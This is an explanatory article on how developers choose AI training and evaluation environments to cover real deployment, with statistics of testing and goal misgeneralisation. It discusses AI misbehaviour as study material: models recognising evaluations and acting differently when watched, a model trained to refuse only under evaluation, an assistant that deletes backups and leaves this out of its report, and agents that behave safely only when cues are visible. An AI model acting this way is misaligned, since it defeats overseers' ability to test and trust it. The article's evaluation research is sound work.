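# Choosing training and evaluation environments that cover how an AI system will be deployed

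## What it means for training and tests to cover deployment

Coverage is the degree to which the situations developers construct for training and testing an AI system represent the situations in which people later use it. It currently matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer first trains such a model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In a later stage, post-training, the developer rewards good responses on a much smaller, deliberately chosen set of conversations and tasks, and before release it tests the model on another chosen set. Each of these constructed situations, with its prompt, tools and scoring method, is an environment. People then use the released model in more ways than the developer anticipated. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), writing about Anthropic's Claude models in *Teaching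 Claude Why*, concede that no developer can list, let alone train on, every scenario in which a model might misbehave. Developers therefore depend on generalisation, in which behaviour learned in some situations carries over to others.

The running example from here on is an invented assistant that its developer trained and tested entirely in chat, where a person types a question, the assistant replies, and the person decides what to do with the reply. A firm then gives the assistant an email account and a shell (a program for running typed commands on the firm's computers) and asks it to move all customer records to a new database over the coming week, with nobody looking at the work until Friday.

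When a model tested in chat is deployed as an agent, nearly everything around it changes. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) sorts the changes into inputs, outputs, interaction and internal processing. A chat test usually gives the model a short description in which someone has already selected the relevant facts. In the paper's example, the test prompt states that the company will retire the model tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office gossip, with one cheerful email about a model upgrade among them. The agent outputs commands instead of advice, and a scaffold, the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and repeated steps, carries them out. The agent's earlier mistakes become part of its later input. The scaffold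 also prompts the model to plan and to break up the task, which changes how it works through a problem. The paper calls its evidence preliminary, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who infers an agent's behaviour from a chat model's answers.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction is harmless but the scene makes it dangerous. In one, the robot must clear a knife off a cutting board when the only free surface is a child's toy box. Each model did each task through six interfaces, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm, and the input always included the clue to the danger. The share of episodes with a hazardous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download),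 while the three closed models showed no measurable change. One open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%, although in chat it had looked as safe as the two GPT models. Eleven tasks and one simulated arm are too few to estimate a rate for robots in general, but they show that a good chat score can fail to carry over to other interfaces, and that you can't tell from the score alone whether it will.

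### Why nobody can test every combination

A deployment setting is best described as a combination of features, because changing any of them may change what the model does. The last column of the table below gives a deliberately rough count of the options for each feature.

| Feature | In the chat tests | At the firm | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | one person with a question | an employee, plus whoever writes to the inbox | 5 |
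| Task | answer the question | move the customer records | 40 |
| Tools | none | email and shell | 1,024 |
| Scaffold | a chat window | a program with memory and repeated steps | 5 |
| Length | minutes | a week | 4 |
| Oversight | a person reads every reply | a check on Friday | 4 |
| Stakes | a poor answer | lost customer data | 3 |

The 1,024 comes from ten possible tools, each either present or absent, which makes 2¹⁰ sets. Together, the options give 5 × 40 × 1,024 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 49,152,000 settings. At one test per second, a developer would need about nineteen months to try each setting once, and week-long tasks would take far longer. The number of tests in real studies multiplies in the same way, at a far smaller scale. Alt crossed eleven tasks with six interfaces, six models, up to three versions of each scene and ten repetitions, for a total of 11,480 episodes on a single type of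 robot arm.

Evaluators don't need to test all 49 million combinations. Many will never occur, and many others surely produce the same behaviour, so one test could cover thousands. But it is hard to know which ones evaluators can skip. Features also interact. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a stress test in which the same scaffold raised one model's score on one measure to the maximum and left another model's score unchanged. The paper recommends that evaluators report the whole configuration they tested and limit their claims about deployment to what that configuration supports. The list of options can also grow after release because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out, outsiders can build a released model into any number of scaffolds, most of which its developer neither writes nor controls.

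### Whether a situation appears, and how often

Tests can fail to match deployment by leaving out a kind of situation or by including it in the wrong proportion. Researchers use the term "distribution" to describe both the set of situations a model encounters and how often each occurs.

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealClawBench*, measured the mismatch for OpenClaw, an agent program that developers use to inspect code, edit files and run commands. They sorted 76,155 real sessions into categories of task, did the same for several well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and compared the shares. One of their measures is the total variation distance,

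TV = ½ Σ |p − q|,

where p is a category's share of the real sessions, q is its share of the benchmark, and the sum runs over all categories. It equals the fraction of the benchmark that one would have to move into other categories to match real use. For WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, the distance was 1.000: no category in common. SWE-bench, which consists of software repairs, overlapped with real use but stood at 0.804. Claw-Eval, which other researchers had designed for OpenClaw itself, still stood at 0.538. The benchmark that Lv and colleagues built from real sessions came to 0.271, and it remained the closest when they repeated the comparison on 11,638 later sessions that had contributed no tasks to it. A distance of 1 does not make a benchmark unrealistic, as they note themselves. Plenty of people want an agent to operate websites, only not this population of users. Coverage is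 always coverage of some particular deployment.

This pattern extends beyond OpenClaw. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps agent benchmarks onto the full range of human occupations and finds that they are concentrated in mathematics and engineering, while much employment and economic value is in other fields. Even TheAgentCompany, a 175-task benchmark of general office work, covers only 30.4% of the work domains in the paper's classification.

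The mix of tasks in a test set matters because the overall score is an average across them. Suppose an assistant mishandles 1% of chat requests and 20% of email tasks. Its failure rate is just under 2% on a test set with 95% chat and 5% email, but 12.4% at a firm where 60% of the work is email and the rest is chat. If the developer knows the firm's mix, it can reweight the results by category, and Lv and colleagues define a score that does this. Reweighting can't account for a category with no test tasks, because there is no measured failure rate to weight, and it is unreliable for a category with very few. In a set of 200 tests with ten email tasks, the assistant would complete all ten without a failure about one time in nine. A coverage gap is therefore a kind of deployment setting that training or testing either leaves out or samples too thinly to support a conclusion.

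Matching the proportions found in real use suits a developer who wants to know how often something will go wrong. To test rare situations with severe consequences, the developer has to include them in far greater proportion than users produce them, or the tests will contain none. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, accept that stress tests are useful for covering such situations, but object to using them to estimate how often failures will happen. They instead replay real conversations with an unreleased model.

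### Training on a setting and testing in it

Once the assistant's developer notices that email is missing, it can add email tasks to training or to the tests. Testing on email tasks shows the developer how the assistant handles them, but only training on them changes how it behaves. A developer can easily cover a kind of task in one and not the other. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, trace misconduct by Claude 4 in tests with tools largely to safety training that took place almost entirely in chat.

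Using the same email tasks for training and testing spoils the test. If the assistant has never trained on them, fifty email scenarios can represent the thousands that nobody wrote, because it has had no more practice on those fifty than on the rest. After it trains on them, a good score may reflect only that practice. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios that closely resembled one of their tests, misbehaviour on that test fell, but separate automated audits found no such improvement. The researchers consider such training risky because it removes a way to detect misconduct while leaving most of the misconduct in place.

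Developers therefore use a held-out evaluation, a test kept out of training so that practice cannot explain a good score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) sets two conditions for such a test. It must come from a different domain or use new scenarios, so that memorising the training material does not help, and it must probe the same mechanism of failure. A model that lies under pressure and a model that lies because its instructions tell it to are both deceptive, but a fix for one may not affect the other, so a test of the second would be a poor check on a fix for the first.

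### Shifts in kind, shifts in time

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training or testing and those in deployment. In a lateral shift, whole kinds of task are missing from training, often because they are hard to grade, because users keep the data private, or because few people need them. The assistant's email account and its week-long task are examples. A temporal shift arises because deployment comes later than training. The assistant will encounter software versions that did not exist when its developer trained it, and even a developer who retrains every month on recent use is training on data from the previous month. More varied training tasks can narrow a lateral shift, but they don't remove the delay between training and deployment.

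In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built small models that visibly fail under both shifts. They taught a model to answer multiple-choice questions according to a mixture of "policies", each of which answers under some labels and refuses under others. The questions are the same under every label. With six labels, they rewarded correct answers under three. Accuracy rose to about 60% under those three and fell to zero under the others. In a second version, the labels were years. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 raised accuracy for each year in turn but left 2027 at zero. The 2027 result was built in, because none of the planted policies answers questions from that year, and the paper claims only an existence proof. The demonstration is still useful because it shows that training can select among behaviours a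 model already has without changing them. Scores on the trained labels look the same whether training has selected behaviours or changed them.

The refusing models could also have answered correctly, so their failure was one of conduct. A model fails in conduct when it can do the right thing but does something else, and in competence when it can't do the right thing. If the assistant loses track of its own notes on Wednesday and migrates half the records twice, it has failed in competence. Deleting the backups to free disk space would be a failure of conduct if it had correctly explained in chat the week before why that should never be done. Alt's robots mostly failed in conduct. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before it acted.

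If a system lacks skill in a new setting, more practice there is an obvious remedy. Its conduct is harder to judge from a limited set of tests. Brown and Young (2026) explain in *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* that developers can collect evidence only on inputs that are safe to test, and that several underlying motivations could produce the same good behaviour on those inputs. In their toy example, an agent that has learned to reach red diamonds in a maze may be pursuing red things or diamond-shaped things, and developers can't tell which from mazes where a red diamond is the only goal.

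### Tests that a model can recognise

Even if the developer's tests match the week at the firm in tasks and proportions, the model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may then behave well because it is being examined, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. They showed twelve models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model did best.

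A model that can tell tests from deployment when asked may not consider the question unasked, or act on it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures this ability separately from what the model does unprompted. It also notes that if the tasks themselves arouse suspicion, and the same tasks occur in deployment, the suspicion will arise there too, so the test still represents deployment reasonably well. The problem can nonetheless be serious in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

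A model may register that it is being tested without saying so, which is one reason to examine its activations, the numbers each layer of a neural network computes before the model outputs a word. Researchers can record these activations and train a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examines six models, and in each one a simple probe distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This does not establish that the models use the difference, since a probe may be detecting only superficial features such as tidy formatting. But researchers can record activations for any input, including one from a setting where nobody has yet worked out how to score the outcome.

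The developer of the assistant can run perhaps a few thousand tests against 49 million combinations, and faces three questions. The first is which small set of training and test environments would justify confidence about the settings outside it. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats the whole problem of getting AI systems to do what people want as one of extending success on trained requirements to unseen ones, but leaves open when this happens. The second question is what activations can add to the record of behaviour, and in particular whether they can give warning before the assistant fails in a new setting. The third is which gaps the developer should close first, since some will remain whatever it does.

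## Theory: how many test environments are enough

Suppose the developer of the email assistant could draw its tests at random from the very conversations that users will later have. It runs 1,000 of them, and the assistant never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. A rate of 1% would produce it only 0.004% of the time, so the developer can dismiss 1%. A rate of 0.3% would produce it about 5% of the time, and 5% is the customary cut-off. After n clean tests, the highest rate that the developer still has to reckon with is the solution of

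(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: if n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That is, if the rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such rounds of testing would produce no failures.

This formula does not depend on the number of possible settings. A sample of 1,000 random draws gives the same bound on the average failure rate whether deployment contains a hundred combinations of users, tasks and tools or 49 million, much as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

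An average can still hide rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in 1 million tests is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 10%. The developer would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. Users may encounter it much sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the failure rate, so at 50 million conversations a week, this failure would occur about five times a week. The paper also notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in expected failures, and that the comparison changes with the definition of failure (harmful answers only, or also answers that should have been refusals, or also gibberish).

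Testing usually turns up failures. The developer fixes them and then wants to know how likely the next session is to reveal a new kind of failure. The classic Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. If 40 kinds have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the estimate is 4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability instead, which stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever they stop testing.

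Their method can be described as a gambler betting, session after session, that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold u. A session without one multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λu, where λ is the size of the bet, and a session with one multiplies it by 1 + λ(u − 1). If the true chance is above u, the odds are against the gambler, who has at most a one in twenty chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by twenty. A twentyfold gain is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below u. On 4,961 real sessions of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify a chance below 10%. With no failures at all, 29 tests would have been enough to support the same 10% limit. The 3,045 figure depends on how a language model and a clustering program sorted the failures, since more failures would count as new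 if the categories were finer.

### When the mix of tests differs from the mix of use

These bounds require tests that come from the deployment distribution. A developer can get close to that by sampling real traffic, but a new deployment like the firm's has no traffic yet. Say email work makes up 0.1% of 10,000 tests and 5% of deployment, and that the assistant passes every test. Applied to the whole set, the rule of three gives a failure rate below 0.03%. But the clean result on email rests on ten tests. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 25.9%, so the assistant could be mishandling a quarter of its email tasks. (The shortcut 3/n would give 30%; it is too crude for so few tests.)

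In the worst case consistent with the clean record, every failure occurs in email, which was tested least. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 5% × 25.9% = 1.3%, about 43 times the naive figure. Over a million conversations, the developer has to allow for 13,000 failures instead of 300.

The remedy is stratified sampling. The developer divides deployment into strata, such as email and everything else, and decides in advance how many tests each one gets. The developer then weights each stratum's results by its share of deployment. The table compares three ways of dividing 10,000 clean tests between the strata.

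| Email tests | Other tests | Email failure rate could be up to | Overall failure rate could be up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,990 | 25.9% | 1.3% |
| 500 | 9,500 | 0.60% | 0.030% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.057% |

Moving 490 tests to email brings the overall bound back down to 0.03%. Splitting the tests evenly makes the bound on the email failure rate another ten times tighter, but nearly doubles the overall bound. A developer might accept the looser overall bound if email failures do more harm than other failures.

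Reweighting can also correct, to a limited extent, a test set whose proportions don't match deployment. Each test's weight is its setting's share of deployment divided by that setting's share of the tests. For email in the original set, the weight is 5% / 0.1% = 50. A single failure among the ten email tests would move the estimated overall rate from zero to 0.5%, so the estimate depends heavily on a few tests. Li, Hays and colleagues use the same ratio in their gambler's bets and require it to be known and bounded. A developer can keep every weight at or below 2 by drawing half its tests from the deployment mix, however it chooses the other half.

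Knowing the ratio is harder, because before release nobody knows how much of the firm's work will be email. If the share could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the overall bound from the first row of the table ranges from 0.5% to 2.6%. Weights also correct only the proportions between strata, so they don't help if the email tests use tidy inboxes and the firm's inbox is messy.

One test set may have to serve many customers, each with a different mix. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, work out what this costs. To estimate m customers' failure rates to within ε, a developer needs on the order of m/ε² tests if the customers have nothing in common, which is no better than testing for each one separately. If their uses overlap, the developer can draw one sample from a common mix q and reweight it for each customer. The price then depends on how far the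 customers' mixes p lie from q, measured by

χ²(p‖q) = Σ (p − q)²/q.

Wu and colleagues choose the q that makes the largest distance to any customer as small as possible, and call that distance V. The number of tests is on the order of (1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε², where δ is the accepted chance of getting at least one customer wrong. With twenty customers who share no tasks, V is 19. If each customer instead uses half of a common pool of tasks, and uses each task in that half equally often, V is at most 1, so 1 + V drops from 20 to at most 2.

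If a customer nobody planned for has a mix of categories within total variation distance d of one already tested, the failure rates on the two mixes differ by at most d. This guarantee is weak at the distances found in practice. Even the benchmark that Lv and colleagues built from OpenClaw sessions was 0.271 away from real use, so its unweighted score could be off by up to 27 percentage points even if the agent behaved identically within each category.

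### From single steps to a week of work

The developer also has to decide what counts as one test. Suppose it checks 1,000 isolated steps of the database migration and finds no mistakes. The rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.3% per step. But if the whole job takes 1,000 steps, and each fails independently at a rate of 0.3%, there is a 95% chance that at least one will go wrong. The system could therefore pass all 1,000 tests and still botch the migration nearly every week. To show by the same rule that the failure rate for whole weeks is below 1%, the developer would need 300 weeks without a failure.

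The arithmetic is different when evaluators worry that an agent will complete a dangerous sequence of steps, such as setting up its own servers and acquiring resources. They often split such a task into milestones, start the agent at each one, and record whether it gets any further. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what a record of nothing but failed attempts establishes about an agent that can keep trying. The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. With k milestones, each passed with small probability p, the chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly B·pᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (B·p)ᵏ/k!, which grows much faster with B. For four milestones, each with ten failed attempts on record, evaluators can certify at 97.5%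 confidence that the chance of completion is at most 1%. That bound holds for at least 169 attempts if failures send the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress.

Both figures assume that the success rates measured from prepared starting points are at least as high as those in deployment, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the tests don't check it. In their example of how it can fail, both steps of a two-step attack succeed only at the 1% of companies where someone has left a password exposed. Tested separately, each step succeeds 1% of the time, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.01% for the pair. The real figure is 1%, because the second step works at every company where the first does.

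### Coverage-driven verification

Random sampling suits a developer who knows roughly what deployment looks like. Engineers who test self-driving cars often can't wait for random sampling to produce fog, a roundabout and a cyclist on the wrong side of the road together, so they use coverage-driven verification, a method also applied to electronic systems. The team chooses the dimensions along which situations differ, such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other drivers, and lists the values each can take. It then generates scenarios that cover every combination of values, usually for two dimensions at a time, and chooses everything else at random. For each combination, the team records how many scenarios it has run and how many went wrong. It divides combinations where failures cluster into narrower ones, and adds a dimension when the existing ones can't explain a failure.

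For an AI system's conduct, the dimensions might be the temptation to misbehave, what the system knows, its role, the severity of the consequences, the principle at stake and any complicating circumstance. With five values each, these six dimensions have 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. There are 15 pairs of dimensions with 25 pairs of values each, or 375 pairs to cover, and every test contains 15 of them. The minimum is thus 25 tests, and 25 are enough. Number each dimension's values from 0 to 4, take every choice of two numbers a and b from 0 to 4, and set the six dimensions to

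a, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b, and b,

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. Any two of the six entries determine a and b, so every pair of values occurs in exactly one test. A similar construction with three numbers covers every triple of values in 125 tests.

The saving is just as large for the firm's 49 million settings. If each of the ten tools counts as a yes-or-no dimension, 200 tests can include every pair of options, because the largest pairing, 40 tasks with 5 types of user, has 200 combinations.

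How useful those tests are depends on how many conditions must coincide before the system fails. In the six-dimensional example, 25 tests contain only 500 of the 2,500 possible triples. If the assistant deletes backups only when it is short of disk space, facing a deadline and working unobserved, the pairwise set has a one in five chance of including that combination. Even then, a single test may miss the failure, since language models don't respond the same way every time. To bound the failure rate for each pair below 10%, the developer needs 29 tests per pair without a failure. This takes 29 freshly randomised copies of the set, or 725 tests, which is still under 5% of the combinations. The resulting rates describe the developer's random scenarios, in which every value is equally common, so they must be reweighted to estimate failure rates in deployment.

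The case for applying the method for vehicles to language model behavior is an argument by analogy, with acknowledged weaknesses. Nobody knows in advance which dimensions are the right ones. If the map omits disk space, the developer may never vary it, and every cell can look covered while the dangerous condition is missing. Long tasks are harder still, because an agent that runs a business for months can reach a vast number of states, and the list of circumstances that might matter grows with them. This remains an open problem.

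A failure rate of 0.1% is informative when situations arise by chance, but an attacker who has found a failing input can submit it every time. A model that is already deceiving its developer poses much the same problem. The method is better suited to a mostly well-behaved system that fails in unusual situations. Randomising the scenarios may also make the tests somewhat harder for such a system to recognise.

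### Failures that tests can miss indefinitely

Wu and colleagues prove a result that quantifies the attacker's advantage. An evaluator must estimate how many of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs a model gets wrong. The evaluator can choose each query based on earlier answers but can't look inside the model. Suppose one model is flawless and another fails only on a randomly placed block of W consecutive inputs. With T queries, the evaluator's chance of hitting the block is at most T × W / 2ⁿ. If that bound is a quarter or less, there is at least a three-quarters chance that the two models give identical answers to every query, in which case any estimate will be wrong for at least one of them.

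With n = 30 there are about 1.07 billion inputs, and a million queries can't reliably distinguish a perfect model from one that fails on 267 of those inputs. Even a small program can have such faults, because checking whether a number lies between two limits takes very little code. The theorem holds even when the number of queries exceeds the length of the model's full description.

The rule of three still holds. A block of 267 inputs is a quarter of a millionth of the total, well below the failure rate of 3 in a million that would remain possible after a million random tests with no failures. The theorem rules out the stronger claim that the model never fails, or fails on at most a handful of inputs. That matters if an attacker can search for the block or if one customer's work falls inside it.

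A guarantee becomes possible when a model's answers on tested inputs constrain its answers on untested ones. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones in a chosen set of positions is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the evaluator knows that the model computes a parity function, ten random tests have a 99.9% chance of detecting a wrong one. Nobody has identified a comparable constraint for language models. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks, but they haven't proved it.

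In the theorem, the failing inputs are too few to find, but tests can also miss failures that are very common in deployment. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a bridge over lava on a ten-by-ten grid. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails along the bridge. In deployment the lava is the same, but only half the layouts have guardrails. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another also tries to save steps, so it takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the shortcut-taker 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

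More layouts of the same kind would not have helped, because the two agents behave alike on all of them. Santos-Grueiro uses the term "normative indistinguishability" for cases where different underlying aims produce the same distribution of everything the evaluator can observe. The accompanying theorem assumes that the tests cover only some of the possible situations, that a model can respond to cues that accompany testing, and that two models exist that agree in every test but differ elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost directly from the last assumption, so the dispute is over how often real training produces such pairs.

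Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to output "refuse" under a notice that it was being evaluated and "comply" under a notice of deployment. The experiment was a response to the objection that training might favour a simpler model with no special rule for tests. The fine-tuned model gave the right label every time on new prompts, but in only 15.9% of cases when the notices were reworded with the same meaning. A language model can evidently hold a rule of this kind, but this one was trained in on purpose and was closely tied to the wording.

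For the lava bridge, the practical remedy is cheap. The deployment figures imply that the shortcut-taker fails about 97% of the time when there are no guardrails, so a single layout without them would almost certainly expose it. The evaluator only has to think of removing them. Failing that, it can try to make tests and deployment harder to tell apart. Santos-Grueiro derives the bound

D ≤ √(2I),

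where D is the total variation distance between a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment, and I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the model's observations reveal about which of the two it is in. For the guardrails, I is about 0.216 in natural-logarithm units, which caps the difference at 0.66. If 95% of deployment layouts had guardrails, the cap would fall to 0.19.

### Testing the training process in simulated worlds

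*Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025), a talk by a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposes evaluating the code that trains a model, because the finished model may behave differently outside its tests. The developer would build many simulated worlds, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated inhabitants, and run the whole training process from scratch in each. It would then deploy each resulting model in its simulated world, and a short program would decide whether things had gone wrong, for instance whether the AI had seized control. Since no real people would be at risk, the developer could run each simulation to its end and observe consequences that would be too dangerous to wait for in reality.

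The sample now consists of worlds, and the same statistics apply. If 300 worlds are drawn independently from some distribution and the process succeeds in all 300, the chance of failure in the next draw is below about 1% with 95% confidence. A model that behaves well in its tests and badly afterwards would count as a failure, provided the simulation runs long enough to include the period after the tests. This solves the lava-bridge problem within each world.

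Kalai acknowledges that the guarantee extends to reality only if the real world is a plausible draw from the same distribution. If every simulated world has cruder people or more uniform text than the real one, those features have the same role as the guardrails, and a training process could succeed in all 300 worlds and fail in the real world. Kalai argues for using many worlds because a single simulation, however careful, gives no guarantee if it is wrong, while a broad range has a better chance of exposing the problem. The 300 worlds would also require 300 complete training runs, and Kalai leaves open how to make that affordable. A developer that trained smaller models in the simulations to save money would also have to assume that the process works the same way at full size.

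## Theory: which training environments carry over to new settings

The developer of the email assistant also has to choose training environments, and can again include only a few thousand, though there are millions of settings. The choice matters because good behaviour in training usually fits more than one rule, as it did for the agent that learned to reach red diamonds. In chat, the assistant is rewarded for warning users before they delete anything important. It could have learned to protect the data, or to write what a careful reader would approve of. A person reads every reply, so both rules earn the same reward, and more chat training of the same kind would not favour either one. At the firm, the two rules lead to different behaviour on Wednesday, when the disk is full and nobody is reading.

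Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study this problem in mazes. A mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top-left corner of nearly all the training mazes. The intended goal is to go to the cheese. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, meaning one that leads to the same behaviour in most training situations but very different behaviour in some new ones. If the trained mouse runs skilfully past the cheese to an empty corner in a new maze, its ability to navigate has carried over but it does the wrong thing. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

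### Average return and worst-case regret

A level is one fully specified situation, such as a maze with its walls, mouse and cheese in place. The standard training method, domain randomisation, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution and adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the average return, the reward it collects. The alternative uses regret, the gap between the best anyone could have done on a level and what the policy did:

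regret = best achievable return − the policy's return.

Suppose reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, and the cheese lies away from the corner in 1% of the training levels. Only those levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy.

| | Mouse that goes to the cheese | Mouse that goes to the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the other 99% of levels | 1 | 1 |
| Return on the separating 1% | 1 | 0 |
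| Average return in training | 1 | 0.99 |
| Worst regret on any level | 0 | 1 |
| Average return if 90% of deployment levels separate | 1 | 0.10 |

Real training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops within 0.01 of the best average return, the corner-seeking mouse is an acceptable result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that, when returns lie between 0 and 1 and the share of separating levels is no larger than the allowed margin, some policy within that margin of the best average pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but it does not cover whether real training tends to settle on one rule over another.

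Minimax expected regret training looks for the policy with the smallest expected regret when an adversary chooses the levels. Against the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would choose only separating levels, so the mouse's shortfall would be 1 instead of 0.01. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that, the policy's expected regret is at most ε on every distribution of levels the adversary could choose, including the one in deployment.

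The adversary must seek high regret, not just low return. If it sought only low return, it could wall off the cheese, so every policy would score zero and the agent would learn nothing from the maze. Regret on that maze is also zero, because no policy could have done better.

The email assistant doesn't see the whole level, so it may be unable to tell that the backup it is about to delete is the only copy. When two situations look identical but call for opposite actions, any policy will have some regret in one of them. The guarantee weakens by the least regret that a single policy can achieve.

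### Results in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried both kinds of training on three families of small mazes. In addition to the corner mazes, they used mazes where the cheese usually sits on a dish, which makes "go to the dish" the proxy, and mazes where the mouse spends keys to open chests. The usual key maze has three keys and ten chests, so picking up every key makes sense. The separating key mazes have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that collects every key wastes time. The researchers varied the share of separating mazes in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the mice only on separating mazes.

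Under domain randomisation, the mice pursued the proxy goal until it differed from the intended goal in about 10% of training levels in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish mazes. A developer who adds a handful of unusual scenarios to a large training set may therefore see no benefit from them.

The regret-based methods did better in most cases. One of them stores the randomly drawn levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner mazes, every regret-based method prevented the failure when 1% of levels were separating. The strongest combination was ACCEL with a program that calculated the best possible return for each maze. It prevented the failure in all three families at every non-zero share of separating levels tested.

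Each of the other combinations failed below some share of separating levels. If the random draw never supplies a separating level, the adversary has none to store, and in the main experiments the edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into one. When the edits could do this, ACCEL was able to prevent the failure even from a starting share of zero.

In the key mazes, ACCEL did worse than plain domain randomisation when it had to estimate regret from experience. The estimate was the highest return the mouse had achieved on a level, minus its current average. A mouse seldom does well by luck on a level with few chests, so the estimate can be too low. Suppose the best possible return is 0.9, while the best so far and the current average are both 0.3. The real regret is 0.6, but the estimate is zero, so the adversary discards a level that the mouse needs to train on.

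### Generating and scoring the separating cases

Developers can apply the theory without knowing the proxy in advance, which is its main advantage for those who can't foresee how the assistant will go wrong. They still need a way to generate separating levels and a way to score them.

Scoring is difficult even in games. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes the ideal outcome as an equilibrium between the agent and the level generator, where the agent can solve every solvable level if the rewards meet certain conditions. But *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that nobody can compute exact regret in a complex environment, because doing so requires the policy that training is meant to find. Its method instead favours levels with high "learnability", which the agent solves sometimes but not reliably.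 This is a sensible way to build skill, but it could miss a proxy goal that the agent has already settled on. A mouse that always heads for the corner fails nearly every separating level every time, so those levels would have low learnability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

For the email assistant, the generator would have to produce weeks of work in which protecting the data and pleasing a reader call for different actions, and the scorer would have to recognise the right action. If the scorer gives full marks to any tidy report on Friday, an assistant that deleted the backups and left this out of the report has no measured regret, so the adversary gains nothing by selecting that case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward on the separating levels and concede that real reward functions may be wrong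 on such levels. They hope that more capable AI systems will also make better adversaries, but a better adversary with the same faulty scorer would still search in the wrong places.

### Evening out the training mix

A developer without an adversary can at least avoid training heavily on some kinds of task and hardly at all on others. In *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) conclude that if deployment could be any sufficiently varied mix of situations from a known domain, the safest training distribution is the uniform one, in which every part of the domain is equally common.

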